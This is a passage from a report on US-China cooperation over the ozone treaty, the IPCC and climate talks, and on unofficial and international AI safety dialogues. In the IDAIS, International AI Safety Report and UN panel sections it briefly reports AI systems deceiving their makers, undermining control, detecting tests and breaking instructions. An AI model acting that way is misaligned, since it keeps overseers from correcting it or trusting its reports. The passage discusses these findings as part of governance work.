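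Substitutes made the ozone treaty affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and said it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation made them profitable. Some Europeans suspected that American companies already had substitutes and were using the ozone scare to capture the market. This suspicion didn't stop the treaty, partly because European companies could make substitutes too.

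American officials also had a strong economic reason to support the cuts. Government economists estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. They expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. This is the easy case in the sharing model, where a country does better by acting whatever its rival does.

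According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that the layer will return to its 1980 state by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that chemicals used as raw materials in factories, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

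In 2018 the Montreal Protocol faced a dispute over blame much like the one over COVID-19. American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the treaty had banned its production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories during the trade war with the United States, and emissions soon fell again. Foreign scientists could make their case without Chinese records, and the Chinese government could blame small illegal producers.

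Such checks depend on monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a $695 million fund for developing countries but not on arrangements for new stations.

The US government has stayed in the ozone treaty while leaving climate bodies. President Trump's order of 7 January to leave 66 bodies, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the IPCC and the UN climate convention but not the ozone treaty. Two of the four scientists leading the treaty's 2026 assessment work for American agencies, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). American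 companies sell substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas climate policy threatens the country's coal, oil and gas producers.

### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess what scientists know about climate change. It does no research and relies mainly on published work, so rivals reveal few secrets by taking part. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected scientists who lead each group choose authors from the nominees and from other experts they know (IPCC, 2024).

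IPCC authors publish their answers to comments on two full drafts. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then comment on the final version of the summary for policymakers. IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments for the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023.

Government delegates then meet for a week or more to approve the summary line by line. They accept the much longer underlying report without debating its wording. According to IPCC (2024), the authors attend to make sure any changes are consistent with the full report.

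The political scientist Kari De Pryck, who has observed these sessions since 2014, describes in *Governmental Approval* what happens to a disputed sentence. The chair first sends the countries that object to talk with the authors in a corner of the hall. If many countries object, the chair sets up a separate group led by two delegates, one from a rich country and one from a developing country. The group may find new wording or record the disagreement. Governments may also agree to delete the sentence. De Pryck judges that most comments make the text clearer, but countries fight over statements that could weaken their position in climate negotiations.

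Such a fight took place at the 2014 session in Berlin. The authors had written that emissions rise with income and had grouped countries by income in graphs. One of them, David Victor, told National Geographic (2014) that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia objected. The graphs suggested that fast-growing economies should share the burden of cutting emissions, a year before the Paris Agreement was adopted. Delegates removed the graphs from the summary, but they stayed in the full report. Rich countries also had objections, according to Dialogue Earth. Some authors complained that governments had turned the summary for policymakers into one written by policymakers.

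Authors can resist governments' edits. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice that year, the philosopher John Broome and his co-authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day. However, authors may not be wholly independent of their governments. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties between authors and officials of the same nationality can bias the resulting report.

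Approving an IPCC text also binds governments only weakly. The Trump administration approved the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming but stated for the record that this was not an endorsement. At the UN climate conference that year, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Disputes in the IPCC usually set rich countries against poor ones, or oil exporters against the rest. China and the United States often oppose each other there, but seldom over their own rivalry. In March 2023, six weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, both delegations approved the final report of the sixth assessment.

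### An empty American chair

In March 2025 the United States missed an IPCC session for the first time since the panel's founding. The session was in Hangzhou, China, and American officials had been refused permission to attend. NASA ended its support for the working group on emissions cuts, which has an American co-chair. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawals reports that the US government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing in 2025. The United States had provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

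American scientists are still taking part. Universities and observer organisations nominated them instead, and 55 authors of the three main reports work at American institutions. Foundations and an alliance of universities help pay for their travel. This resembles the American Academy's rescue of IIASA in the 1980s, except that the scientists have no vote. Officials from other countries, including China, will approve the reports' wording without an American delegation.

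The panel's worst dispute in 2026 concerns timing. Many governments want the three reports finished before a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some published later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session. Supporters of a later date say developing countries need more time to review the drafts (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) presents the slower schedule as a way to avoid "politicising" the science. In October, the options for finishing ranged from September 2028 to July 2029.

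Governments had failed six times to settle the schedule, and in October they also failed to agree on a budget. On 4 December they approved a 2027 budget but postponed the decision on the schedule until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Because decisions require consensus, no member can be outvoted, which gives each a reason to stay but also lets a few countries hold up the work.

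### From a research centre to a joint announcement

The United States and China also built a climate channel between them. In November 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, with $150 million for five years, half from each country. Its teams worked on cleaner coal, vehicles and energy-saving buildings. Each country paid its own researchers, and the two sides agreed in advance on who would own any inventions. These arrangements reduced the harm from leakage, although companies were still wary of bringing their best technology.

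Obama and Xi Jinping, Hu's successor, used the channel for larger agreements. In 2013 they agreed to work through the Montreal Protocol to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and are strong greenhouse gases. That deal helped produce the protocol's Kigali Amendment of 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

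In November 2014, after months of secret talks, the two presidents announced their emissions targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Each government had long used the other's inaction as an excuse, so the announcement made the 2015 Paris Agreement much easier to reach.

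The channel shrank after President Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement. The research centre kept working into the final years of its second five-year phase, but the governments did not renew it. Five days after Trump's announcement, Xi met Jerry Brown, the governor of California, and the state signed a clean-energy agreement with China's science ministry. California's universities later set up a climate institute that works with Tsinghua University.

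### The oasis and the desert

President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and appointed John Kerry, a former secretary of state, as climate envoy. Kerry knew his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, from the Paris negotiations. The Americans hoped to protect the climate talks from disputes over trade, Taiwan and human rights. Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told Congress that climate and human rights abuses were things "we can separate out", according to CNN (2021).

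China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected the idea in a video call with Kerry on 1 September 2021. China Daily's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) reproduces the ministry's account. Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert. He wanted Washington to stop treating China as a threat and to act on two lists of Chinese demands.

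In the same call, Wang said that climate cooperation "benefits all mankind". He accepted that the risk was shared but still made cooperation depend on American behaviour. The claim that a shared risk keeps channels open assumes that a government which believes in the danger will protect the channel that deals with it, but Wang treated the channel as something China was giving the United States.

The Chinese position was more than a bargaining tactic. In June 2021 the United States had blocked imports of some solar panel materials from Xinjiang because of evidence of forced labour. China could reasonably answer that Washington was linking the subjects too, by asking for faster cuts in emissions while restricting Chinese products that would help make them. Americans could reply that cheaper panels did not justify tolerating forced labour. Both arguments are reasons to doubt that climate policy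 can be kept separate from other disputes, since it now affects whole industries.

Kerry and Xie still reached agreement at the Glasgow climate conference that November. In a joint declaration, they promised to work on methane, clean electricity and deforestation, and to set up a working group that was to meet in the first half of 2022.

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China claims the island and treated the visit as a breach of its sovereignty. On 5 August, two days after she left, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended the climate talks, along with cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs.

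These subjects were top priorities for the Biden administration, according to The Diplomat (2022). Kerry called China's decision to suspend the talks disappointing. A Chinese expert quoted in *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) said political trust was fundamental to any cooperation. On 10 August a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the suspension legitimate and said China would stay active in international climate work (CGTN, 2022).

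The spokesman's distinction held, as Chinese and American delegates kept meeting at the IPCC and under the ozone treaty, and universities in the two countries kept working together. In September 2022 the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, though it also voted unanimously that the treaty should stop treating China as a developing country.

| Shock | What stopped | What continued |
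|---|---|---|
| June 2017: Trump announces the US exit from the Paris Agreement | Joint announcements by the presidents and most official climate talks | The research centre, California's contacts, IPCC work |
| August 2022: Pelosi visits Taiwan | Talks between the climate envoys and plans for the working group | IPCC work, ozone meetings, university research |
| January 2025: Trump returns to office | The envoys' talks, the working group and, soon afterwards, the US government's role in the IPCC | Ozone meetings, university and state contacts, American IPCC authors |

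### Strong and fragile for the same reason

The suspension lasted 101 days, until Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022 and agreed to let Kerry and Xie resume the climate talks. The talks on military matters and drugs did not resume for about another year. The shared danger didn't stop China from breaking off the climate talks, but it may have made them easier to restart. China also had little to lose by restarting them, since they involved neither its armed forces nor any concession on Taiwan.

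In November 2023 Kerry and Xie issued a statement after meeting at Sunnylands, an estate in California. It finally set up the working group promised in Glasgow, backed a global goal of tripling renewable energy by 2030, and said that both countries' 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. The working group continued to meet in 2024 under their successors.

The official US-China climate talks ended under Trump, who ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. His administration closed the State Department office that dealt with climate negotiations, and the United States sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in November 2025. The remaining contact is mostly between universities, between American states and Chinese provinces, and between individual scientists.

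China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that climate cooperation shrank under Trump because it had depended on leaders' sponsorship. Leaders' backing meant that one person could end the talks, but it also explains most of what the channel achieved. No university could have offered a national emissions target, and officials in both countries worked harder on joint projects when their presidents wanted something to announce.

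Closing a channel is also a stronger protest when the rival's leader values it. Biden and Kerry had said publicly how much they wanted the climate talks, and China gave up little by suspending them, because neither country's emissions cuts depended on the meetings. For example, Biden signed the largest climate spending law in American history eleven days after the suspension.

Elections weakened the channel even before anyone suspended it. Asia Society noted that Beijing seriously questioned whether any American climate commitment would last, given the split between the parties. The United States did abandon the deal twice under Republican administrations. In the repeated-exchange model, such doubts lead China to give less weight to future meetings, so it has less reason to make concessions now.

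Keeping leaders out also limits a channel's influence on policy. The research centre attracted less attention than the envoys' talks and outlasted the 2017 break, but it changed national policy much less. The 2014 announcement needed two presidents who were willing to agree publicly, and a successor who disagreed with one of them could undo much of it.

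## Unofficial AI dialogues between Chinese and Western experts

Unlike the US-China climate talks, the unofficial AI dialogues don't depend on presidents. Private foundations pay for much of the work.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, has published a survey of these dialogues. A US-China dialogue on the digital economy met for the eighth time in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). A dialogue between Chinese and European experts on AI and security met four times in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). The best-documented are a dialogue on avoiding war, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run, and a series of scientists' meetings on AI's danger to humanity.

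### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019, during the US-China trade war, people from Brookings, a Washington think tank, attended a forum at Tsinghua and asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar with members of both teams, puts the total at 11 rounds by January 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026), the teams then met in Munich, Dubai and Munich again, where more than 40 people took part in the fourteenth round in February 2026.

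Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, worried about an arms race in which each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail, expects it to rush unsafe weapons into service, and is tempted to cut corners too. The teams therefore exchanged memos early on about how they thought AI could fail. Such memos can weaken the case for rushing, and they reveal little about how to build better weapons, so K, the harm from leakage in the sharing model, is low.

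The teams published nothing for the first few years. They made time for dinners and private conversations, which Meserole thinks helped when the pandemic forced them to meet online.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the teams to discuss. An early one combined AI with nuclear weapons. Schneider never specified whether the country whose system malfunctioned was China or the United States, so neither team had to defend its government. When the teams met in person, she put Chinese and American experts on the same side. The two delegations also took turns writing scenarios, which showed what each feared most.

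### Two glossaries

The teams found that they used the same words differently. They took encouragement from the five official nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after about ten years of difficult discussions. Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024. It gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more, apparently "dual-use technology", on 20 January 2026.

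The American and Chinese teams each wrote their own glossary, though people often call the result a joint one. Neither list is official, although the American team took many definitions from Pentagon documents. The Chinese team's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, a distinction the American list doesn't make.

In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, all about risk, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. It defined an existential risk the same way, but for the whole world.

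Twenty percent of the US population is about 68 million people, and 20 percent of the world's is about 1.6 billion. A disaster that killed every American would harm about 4 percent of humanity, so it would count as catastrophic but probably not as existential. Many scientists who warn about AI use "existential" to mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Two delegations could therefore agree that existential risk matters and still have different events in mind.

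### Ranking the dangers of military AI

The teams have also written together about military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. First, a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system starts the crisis. Then the system acts, the action causes deaths or damage, and the harmed state responds. If that state also uses AI systems, those may fail too and make the crisis worse.

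The usual way to decide which crises governments should prevent first is to multiply the probability of each event by its seriousness. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people then ranks the same as one with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000, because each causes 100 expected deaths a year. But nobody has the data to estimate such probabilities for military AI. Sisson suggests instead either counting the scenarios that experts can foresee or starting with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team, recommends starting with mature systems while watching newer ones for sudden advances.

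Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and used to run policy at the Pentagon, points out that the same software can run on civilian and military networks, and that an outsider can't easily tell whether a drone or a satellite uses AI. Any inspection thorough enough to find out could expose weaknesses and invite spying. Seismologists didn't face this problem with the test ban because they could detect many explosions from abroad.

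Kahl therefore proposes smaller steps, which only governments can take. The two countries could exchange descriptions of how they test military AI, without the code, and warn each other before exercises with drone swarms. They could also agree on ways to check that messages on official lines are not AI fakes.

### Red lines, a public good and deception

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere. The founders included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings.

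| Meeting | Date | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design |

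IDAIS dates the first meeting to 31 October, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18–20 October, so 31 October is probably when the statement came out.

The Beijing statement set five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The rule against deception protects the other four, because a system that can hide its abilities can also pass the tests meant to detect them.

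Participants in Venice worked on how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In their statement, they called AI safety a "global public good", the economists' term for something that benefits everyone and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a disease-free world. They suggested that states keep AI safety as a separate area of academic and technical cooperation, as Kerry had tried to do with climate.

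The scientists' statement from the Shanghai meeting warned that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, the kind of behaviour the scientists had wanted to forbid. Hinton signed it, and within days he made his case for sharing at the conference there.

IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. China Focus lists a session in London but gives no date or statement, and the IDAIS website lists only the four meetings above.

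### Unintended war or danger to humanity?

The two dialogues began with different dangers. Edelman, a member of the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that the talks aimed to keep the two countries from "sleepwalking" into a conflict, and that they rest on mutual interest because there is no mutual trust. This framing falls between shared risk and security. Both countries would suffer in a war, but each can take part to protect itself from the other, so a former defence official can join without appealing to the interests of humanity.

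IDAIS statements consistently present AI risk as shared. The Venice statement warns of catastrophe "for all of humanity", as Futurism reported, and the Beijing statement describes how scientists and governments helped avert nuclear war.

The subjects of these dialogues have since converged. The fourteenth Brookings-Tsinghua round covered loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, biological risks and ways to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, has taken part since the beginning. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that the two countries share a responsibility not to contribute jointly to "systemic, or even existential, risk". Fu Ying, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

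The Brookings dialogue lasted more than five years without agreement on IDAIS's main concern. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a Chinese team member, still doubted that current methods would lead to AI with general human abilities, and Xiao said Chinese experts were fiercely divided on whether it was near. Both teams accepted from the start that AI could make war more likely, and that was enough to keep them talking.

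### Crises, donors and guest lists

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began during Donald Trump's first term and has continued through the pandemic, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, American restrictions on advanced chips and two changes of president. The teams held eight rounds from October 2019 to the end of 2023 and six more from February 2024 to February 2026. The dialogue meets the test for durability, although its technical content is modest. Xiao admits that new sanctions made the talks harder and limited their progress.

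IDAIS has continued through one period of serious tension between the US and China. Its scientists met in Shanghai six months after Trump returned to office and three months after he raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 percent.

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Minderoo's founder, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, made his fortune from iron ore sold mainly to China, so he has a commercial as well as a humanitarian reason to want calm. Berggruen also helped host the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Because both dialogues use private money, a hostile Congress cannot cut their funding, but they depend on a small group of donors.

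The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, though their staff can attend. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. Both dialogues are invitation-only and have mostly met outside the United States, so Chinese participants have usually not needed an American visa.

American sanctions may still have affected who took part. In early 2025 the US government put the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its export blacklist. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories from both organisations at the Beijing and Venice meetings, but none at Shanghai. The blacklist restricts sales and doesn't forbid conversation, so their absence may be a coincidence.

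### Did the dialogues shape the nuclear statement?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the dialogue's participants were proud to have agreed on this principle before the presidents endorsed it. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* supports this timing, since it reported the teams' agreement in April 2024. Forrest credited the glossary, but it didn't come out until that August.

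However, the American government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, when Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon. He later led the American team, so on the American side the idea may have passed from the government to the dialogue.

It is harder to explain why China agreed. The dialogue may have helped by letting Chinese experts with links to the state discuss the commitment before their government had to decide on it, much as unofficial talks helped prepare for the Iran nuclear agreement. But the evidence for this comes from the participants and their funder, who want their work to have mattered, and the Chinese government's reasons are not public.

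IDAIS has had more access to officials in China than in the United States. After the discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, scientists met senior Chinese officials, and IDAIS says those in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was among the policymakers and other guests in Venice. The accounts of the four meetings don't name any serving American official.

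### Who is in the room, and who listens?

All five members who described the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue at the 2025 webinar work mainly on policy or international security. People with this background can compare definitions of loss of control, but they may struggle to judge whether a proposed safeguard would work. They do know more than most computer scientists about how wars start, which was the dialogue's original subject. IDAIS includes many leading computer scientists, but its main public results are statements, and the scientists have not used it to run joint experiments.

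The Chinese participants are also close to their government. *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) reports that Tsinghua CISS held a seminar on frontier AI risks in May 2026 with experts from the military's National Defense University. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work for a research academy under China's industry ministry. China Focus notes that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that exchanges led by scientists can take the politics out of safety, but the scientists who met as test-ban experts in Geneva in 1959 still quarrelled.

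Experts with close ties to the state can also carry ideas to people in power, as the Soviet delegates at Pugwash did. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, Chinese experts' published views do not reflect official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. The American side also includes former officials, such as Kahl.

The participants' past jobs haven't given the dialogues much influence in Washington. According to China Focus, the experts who meet their Chinese counterparts and those who brief Congress are largely separate groups. It also finds that there is no process for passing the glossary's definitions to the US agency that sets technical standards.

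Edelman replies that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and need outsiders to work through ideas for them. This explains why officials might find the dialogues useful, but it doesn't show that they use the results. Some lessons may reach companies instead, since Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American AI developers set up.

### The risk of saying too much

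Guest and Williams write that a participant in a meeting might reveal a country's abilities on purpose, to build trust, or by accident, while explaining which research a company is funding. They recommend safer subjects, such as lessons from regulation, ways to detect abnormal behavior in AI systems, and tests for abilities that would help a system evade oversight.

It is uncertain whether such disclosures would speed up a race. Guest and Williams cite one model in which disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

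Washington can also learn about Chinese AI from these conversations. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say that official talks on AI safety offer valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China Focus makes the same claim about unofficial talks and urges Washington to treat them as intelligence, "not concession". This argument may reassure American critics of the dialogues, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to tell participants to say less.

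### Do they last because little is at stake?

The glossaries draw largely on published documents, and IDAIS publishes its statements, so neither government loses much from either. In the sharing model, suppose K is only 0.01 and B, the benefit of a shared finding, is 0.05. Each country then does better by sharing, whether or not its rival shares, and such an exchange could survive almost any crisis. But if both share, each gains only 0.09, compared with 1.4 in the earlier example, where B was 1 and K was 0.6.

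Cancelling such a dialogue would also be a weak protest. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks were not among the contacts that China broke off after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and few people in Washington would have noticed if they had stopped.

But AI in a nuclear crisis is a sensitive subject for Chinese scholars to discuss with a former Pentagon official. The Chinese government could probably have stopped the talks easily, so it must at least have thought them harmless. It may also have found them useful, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

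The participants still avoid the most sensitive exchanges. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advises the two governments to build on existing principles in military matters before they try substantive talks or technical cooperation. K would rise if the governments exchanged the documents on military testing that Kahl wants them to share, or if inspectors got the access to AI models that they would probably need to verify the Shanghai red lines. Neither dialogue has had to handle such material during a crisis.

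## International scientific bodies on AI risk

The organisers of unofficial dialogues invite whom they like, and governments can ignore the results. Since 2023 governments have also asked scientists for advice on the dangers of AI. Chinese and American experts now work together on the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus research agenda, and a United Nations panel. The groups behind all three produce documents but have no laboratories.

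### A report that governments requested but cannot edit

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, sent delegations to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The summit led to a regular scientific report on the most capable AI systems, organised by Britain and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who had just helped to found IDAIS. The first full edition, in January 2025, drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

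More than 30 writers summarised existing research for the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists checked early drafts. The writers then sent a fuller draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments. The government nominees could give only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it.

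Governments approve the wording of summaries published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They don't approve the wording of the International AI Safety Report, so no delegation can change it, but no government has agreed to any of its statements either. The report makes no policy recommendations.

China and 28 other countries nominated experts to the panel for the second edition, but the United States did not. The US government had backed the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the final version of this one after commenting on earlier drafts. American scientists stayed involved, and the writers include people from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

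Beijing officially supports the report, but only one of its writers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, works for a Chinese organisation. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are from Tsinghua University. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no Chinese developer. The report's contributors are therefore better placed to catch mistakes about American AI than about Chinese AI.

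The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier, grouped as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and harm to society as a whole. It warns that more models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

The report may already have influenced Chinese policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting in July 2026 where policy specialists discussed the year's AI summits, without naming the speakers. Participants noted that the report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law and that officials there use them to track problems. If so, scientists from several countries have given China's government some of its vocabulary for AI risk, as Haas's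 theory of epistemic communities would predict. But an anonymous remark is weak evidence, and sharing categories is easier than agreeing on how likely each danger is.

The report meets the test for durability because it continued after a new American government withdrew its support. The test was not hard, since Washington lost nothing by letting American professors summarise published papers.

### Singapore's list of research to do

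Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China. In April 2025, as American tariffs on Chinese goods passed 100 percent, its government brought AI scientists together to agree on which safety research was most urgent. It did so again on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the result of the second meeting.

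The 14-member steering committee has five people from Chinese organisations, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. All of them took part as individuals. Two contributors work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises China's industry ministry. Others work for the government AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, but none work for the American one.

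The 2025 agenda covered ways to assess risk, build safer systems and control them after release. The 2026 agenda adds a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that the first three will not prevent. To guard against loss of control, the scientists want tests that still work on a model that can detect it is being tested. They also want ways to check the AI systems that developers increasingly use to supervise other AI systems.

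A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. For example, an agent should have only the access its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it. The report also compares official rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and describes safeguards that companies already use. The report gives rival developers more practical knowledge than a joint warning would.

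The contributors argue that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what the research finds, often benefits everyone with little or no competitive disadvantage. That is true of the list of priorities, which reveals almost nothing, but some of the research would reveal a great deal. The priorities include harder tests of AI's ability to hack and better accounts of how attackers might use it, and a government may consider its own work on both secret. In the sharing model, K, the harm from leakage, is close to zero for the agenda but could be large for the experiments.

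### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 panel members. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve as individuals until February 2029. Two are from China and two from the United States. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

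The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. In speeches reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" and objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". The American representative framed the issue in terms of security and the Chinese representative mainly in terms of development, and neither based the argument on a danger that both countries face.

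Washington lost support because of its position. Newsday reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) presents the panel's first findings. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its members control the text. They broadly agree on it, but no member has to endorse every point. According to Inter Press Service, Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

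The members still reached some uncomfortable conclusions. They found that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents breaking their instructions. They also pointed out that companies in two countries develop almost all the leading models, and estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Experts from China, Russia and the United States put their names to the report, but it had to satisfy 40 people from very different fields, and many of its findings are general.

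The governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July to discuss AI, with the panel's report before them. Tanner and colleagues describe the meeting as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, scientists and civil society groups. Despite its vote, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

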